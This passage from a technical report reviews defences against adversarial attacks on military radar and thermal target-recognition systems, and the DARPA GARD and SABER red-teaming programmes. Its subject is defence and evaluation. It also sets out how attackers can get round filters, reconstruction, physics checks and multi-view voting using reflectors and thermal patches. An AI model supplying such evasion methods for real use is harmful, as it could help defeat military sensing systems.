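This is far better than the 46.3% in the SMGAA experiment, but the attacks differ too much for a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues gave the scatterer attack only ten steps and kept the scatterers on the vehicle, while SMGAA could also place them in the shadow. They also tested only the two kinds of attack that they had used in training. The best earlier defence in their comparison reached 80.9% under PGD. The earlier defences used ResNet18, while theirs used the larger ResNet50, so network size may account for part of their lead.

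An attacker who knows about this training can add more scatterers or make them brighter. Raising the brightness cap by 1 decibel greatly increased SMGAA's success against normal networks, so a retest should vary both the number of scatterers and their brightness. Neither defence experiment used a fixed arrangement of reflectors optimised for all radar directions, like that of Lemeire and colleagues.

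Training can also include attacks on the radar signal, before the processor forms the image. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues tried this at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (2018), using 715,000 simulated images of cones, cylinders and similar shapes. Their software added a perturbation η to the signal s, formed a new image g(s + η), where g is the image formation, and trained the network on both the original and the new image.

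They measured robustness as the size of the smallest change that alters the label, relative to the size of the image. Training on altered signals raised robustness from 2.01% to 2.13% but lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 87.1%. When they also trained the network to give similar shapes similar features, robustness was 2.24% and accuracy was 88.9%. These robustness gains are about as large as the measurement uncertainty. The test also altered the finished image rather than the signal, so it didn't measure resistance to the kind of attack used in training.

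### Filtering and reconstruction

A filter h cleans the image before it reaches the classifier, so the system's output becomes f(h(x)). A median filter, for example, replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. With a three-by-three window, it removes any bright spot that covers fewer than five of the nine pixels. This eliminates isolated altered pixels, but also small scattering centres that help to identify the vehicle.

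Filtering can appear very effective against attacks that take no account of it, as in tests by Peng and colleagues. An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation fooled eight networks 99.8% of the time on average, but blurring the images with a Gaussian filter cut its success rate to 0.2%. The results don't include the filter's effect on clean images.

The same tests show that an attacker could respond by making the perturbation smooth before any filter is applied. An attack called SVA does this by blurring the gradient over a window of 15 by 15 pixels before every step. At the highest strength tested, SVA succeeded 85.6% of the time without a filter, 83.4% after the Gaussian filter and 77.0% after the median filter.

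An attacker who knows the exact filter can do this systematically by maximising L(f(h(x + δ)), y), which includes the filter h. If the filter has no useful gradient, for example because it rounds grey levels, the attacker can apply it when calculating the classifier's answer but ignore it when calculating the gradient. If the defender chooses the filter at random for each image, the attacker averages the gradient over many random choices.

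Reconstruction goes further and replaces the image altogether. The defender trains a generator G, a network that produces realistic radar images from a short list of numbers z. For each incoming image x, software searches for

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

and the classifier receives G(z*). Patterns that the generator can't produce disappear. Unfortunately, so may an unfamiliar vehicle or a new piece of equipment, which the generator replaces with the closest thing it knows. The search also takes time. If it needs 200 steps of one millisecond each, it takes as long as six frames of video.

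Arun, Soni and Raj (2026), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of SAR ATR via GANs and Deep Learning*, review defences that combine such generators with normalising flows, networks that estimate how probable an image is. They find that these defences handle both attacked images and unfamiliar objects substantially better, but need a lot of memory and training and add considerable delay. They call for less demanding defences that take account of radar physics and come with a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer. Such a proof wouldn't cover a reflector that changes the image by more than that limit.

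An attacker with a copy of the generator can search for a change that survives reconstruction, ideally one that moves z* to another class. This search is slower because each step may require a new reconstruction.

### Checks against the sensor's physics

A tampered image file may contain detail that the radar could not have recorded. In the settings that Peng and colleagues used to imitate MSTAR, the processor takes 85 frequency samples in each direction and pads them with zeros to make an image of 128 × 128 pixels. The genuine signal therefore fills only (85/128)², or 44%, of the image's spatial frequencies. If an attacker changes pixels one by one and the change spreads evenly over all frequencies, 56% of its energy falls at frequencies where a genuine image has almost none.

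If the ground has an average level of 40 and the attack changes every pixel by 8 levels, the energy in the empty part of the spectrum would be about 1.8% of the energy of the ground's echo. Rounding to whole grey levels would put only about 0.002% there. In this ideal case, a simple energy measurement would detect the attack without reducing classification accuracy. Real processors depart from this ideal, so a tester would have to measure the false-alarm rate on genuine images from the same radar.

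The check needs the complex image, because taking the magnitude also spreads the genuine signal into the empty part. The check is also easy to evade. After each step of the attack, the attacker can delete the part of the perturbation outside the radar's band and still have 7,225 complex numbers to choose.

Real reflectors pass this check because the radar records their echoes like any others. To detect them, the defender has to check whether the scene is physically plausible. A strong echo from the ground inside a vehicle's shadow points to tampering or jamming rather than a passive reflector. A vehicle without a shadow is also suspicious. An attacker can avoid putting echoes in the shadow by keeping every scatterer on the vehicle, as Ye and colleagues did.

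An ordinary surface can look only so cold to a thermal camera. On a clear night with the air at 10 °C and an apparent sky temperature of −20 °C, a surface that faces the sky and is as warm as the air looks about 7 °C if it is covered in paint with an emissivity of 0.9, and about −17 °C if it is covered in foil with an emissivity of 0.1. Software could flag any target-sized object with a region that looks more than 10 degrees colder than the air. It would need the camera's original readings, because automatic gain removes the temperature scale. It would also flag wet roofs, windows and bare sheet metal.

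The attacker could respond by using insulation instead of foil. In still, shaded conditions, an insulated surface on a warm body settles between body and air temperature, so it would pass the check. But the contrast would be lower, and simulated patches close to the grey level of their surroundings succeeded much less often, so the check would still make the attack harder.

### Combining several views

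A second or third image helps only if the software combines the results sensibly. Lemeire and colleagues' four reflectors caused a wrong label 69.1% of the time. At that rate, if errors were independent across three images, the recogniser would mislabel all three about a third of the time, label all three correctly only 3% of the time, and produce a mix of right and wrong labels the rest of the time.

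A majority vote would make recognition worse. At least two of the three labels are wrong 77% of the time, and if the wrong labels agree, the vote returns the wrong class. Agreement is plausible because scatterer attacks tend to push each vehicle into the same few wrong classes. Voting helps only when the attack succeeds less than half the time from a single direction.

Using disagreement among the three labels as an alarm works better, and would flag at least 64% of the attacks. With a classifier that is right on 98% of clean images, it would also flag about 6% of untouched vehicles, each of which would need another look. An attacker could respond with eight reflectors, which succeeded from 82.2% of directions. All three labels would then be wrong 56% of the time and mixed only 44% of the time. A better-informed attacker would optimise the reflectors against the combined decision, so that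 the errors also agree.

The target's estimated orientation offers another check. The radar's movement around the target is known, so if it has moved by 40 degrees and the estimated orientation has changed by 110, something is wrong with at least one image. Vehicles whose front and rear look alike would cause some false alarms. Goodwin and colleagues trained one of their networks to estimate the target's orientation, in steps of 2 degrees, as well as its shape. They did this to improve the features the network learns, but it raised measured robustness only from 2.01% to 2.09%.

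For thermal patches, taking the views at different times may help more than taking them from different angles, because the contrast of foil and insulation changes with the weather and the time of day. An attacker who expects both a night flight and a noon flight needs a design that works in both. Waiting for the second view delays recognition, which may be acceptable for a parked truck but not for one about to drive off.

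### Retesting with an attack built for the defence

A stored set of attacked images measures resistance only to those images, which the attacker chose because they fooled the old system. Once the defender changes the weights or adds a filter, the old perturbations are no longer tailored to the system, so accuracy can recover even if equally small new perturbations would fool it. A fair retest gives the attacker the defended system, including every filter and check, and lets them search for new perturbations.

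In this invented example, the defence is a median filter, and the table shows how many of 1,000 images the system classifies correctly.

| System | Clean images | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 980 | 300 | – |
| With filter | 955 | 880 | 340 |

The tester computed the old attack on the unprotected network and the new one through the filter. Assuming that images the system got wrong before the attack stay wrong, the filter cuts the old attack's success rate from 69% to 8%, but the new attack brings it back to 64%. Testing only the old attack would therefore make a nearly useless filter look effective.

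The clean column matters too, because most images are not under attack. With the filter, the recogniser gets 25 fewer of every 1,000 clean images right. The filter therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than about 4% of images are subject to the old attack, or more than 38% to the new one. A force that considers one missed tank worse than many mislabelled trucks would weigh the errors differently, but it would still need all the figures.

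The retest can be too weak. If 20 attack steps do less damage than one, or if the attack fails even when it can change every pixel freely, the attack's search is probably broken. Another warning sign is a transfer attack that beats an attack with full access to the weights. The tester should then repair the attack before crediting the defence with surviving it.

Su and colleagues, whose attack balances deception against visual similarity, report that it remained effective under six defence strategies. Accuracy ranged from 19.90% to 28.81%. The six strategies have the names of attack algorithms, such as FGSM and PGD, which suggests adversarial training with each of them. But the size of the perturbation also changed from one strategy to the next, and accuracy fell steadily as it grew:

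| Defence strategy | Size of perturbation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VT | 0.0310 | 28.81% |
| PGD | 0.0315 | 27.41% |
| NI-FGSM | 0.0330 | 25.19% |
| MI-FGSM | 0.0338 | 24.05% |
| I-FGSM | 0.0342 | 23.25% |
| FGSM | 0.0369 | 19.90% |

The first row is identical to the result the researchers report for their attack without mentioning a defence. The third is identical to the one they got using the detector DETR to judge whether a perturbation was noticeable. The strategies may therefore have changed the strength at which a detector noticed the perturbation, while the classifier stayed the same. Either way, the table can't show how much accuracy any defence restored, because that requires comparing results at the same perturbation size with and without the defence.

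### Official test programmes

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), one of the bodies behind MSTAR, has run two programmes on these problems. The first was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks. The programme was meant to produce defences against broad categories of attack, and evaluations based on realistic scenarios instead of simple scores.

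GARD's public results are mainly tools. Armory is a platform for repeatable tests of defences, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox contains ready-made attacks and defences. APRICOT is a dataset for studying physical patches against object detectors. Google Research contributed a set of defences for evaluators to practise on, each representing a common idea. These can help a tester build adapted attacks, but none of them certifies a thermal or radar recogniser.

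DefenseScoop (2024) reports that GARD was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024. A DARPA official told the outlet that the programme had built state-of-the-art defences against physical attacks and noise patterns, and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), focuses on attack. DARPA's *SABER* states that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the security risks of military AI systems therefore remain largely unknown. The programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years.

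*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation by the programme's manager (Bastian, 2025), compares AI testing with the Pentagon's established cybersecurity procedure, which runs from understanding the requirements to a full adversarial assessment. The presentation describes no equivalent sequence for AI, and no Pentagon organisation with proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams. In March 2025, then, a tester could not simply follow an official procedure for the retest described above.

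SABER's design covers much of what laboratory tests leave out. The ground vehicle may carry optical, thermal, radar and other sensors, and the drone carries an optical and possibly a thermal camera. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the red team must consider effects on several sensors and will work with levels of access ranging from full knowledge of the system to almost none. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the environment, the sensors and the data links.

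The programme measures the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without it. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a normalised scale, and the weights θ add up to one. Suppose the attack slows a vehicle from 5 to 2 metres per second, so that P is 0.4, and T and C are both 0.5. With equal weights, R is 2.1. Halving P to 0.2 raises R to 2.5, but so does cutting T to 0.3 without slowing the vehicle any further. The planned 40% improvement in R could therefore come partly from faster and cheaper attacks, so readers of any future result will need P on its own.

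For drones, Bastian lists the mission failure rate as the measure under attack and the success rate as the measure without an attack. Dividing the failure rate by the success rate would make P rise as the attack improves, so the calculation presumably uses the success rate in both cases.

SABER assesses vulnerability and does not fund defences, although DARPA says the red team will share its findings with the teams that own the systems. The exercises require a security clearance and DARPA must approve every publication, so outsiders may never see the detailed results.

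HigherGov (2026), a site that tracks US government contracts, lists a SABER contract worth up to 3.9 million dollars that runs from February 2026 to January 2028. In May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year SABER contract for about 4 million dollars that includes field tests. If the programme's planned schedule started with the February contract, the ground-vehicle exercise would run until early 2027 and the drone exercise would follow. DARPA's public description states the programme's aims but gives no results so far.

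Meanwhile, the pressure to field such systems has grown. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, notes that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy prioritises speed. The auditors examined uses of AI including automatic target recognition. They found that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which received some of GARD's tools, faces problems with staffing and with coordination across the department in its work on responsible AI.
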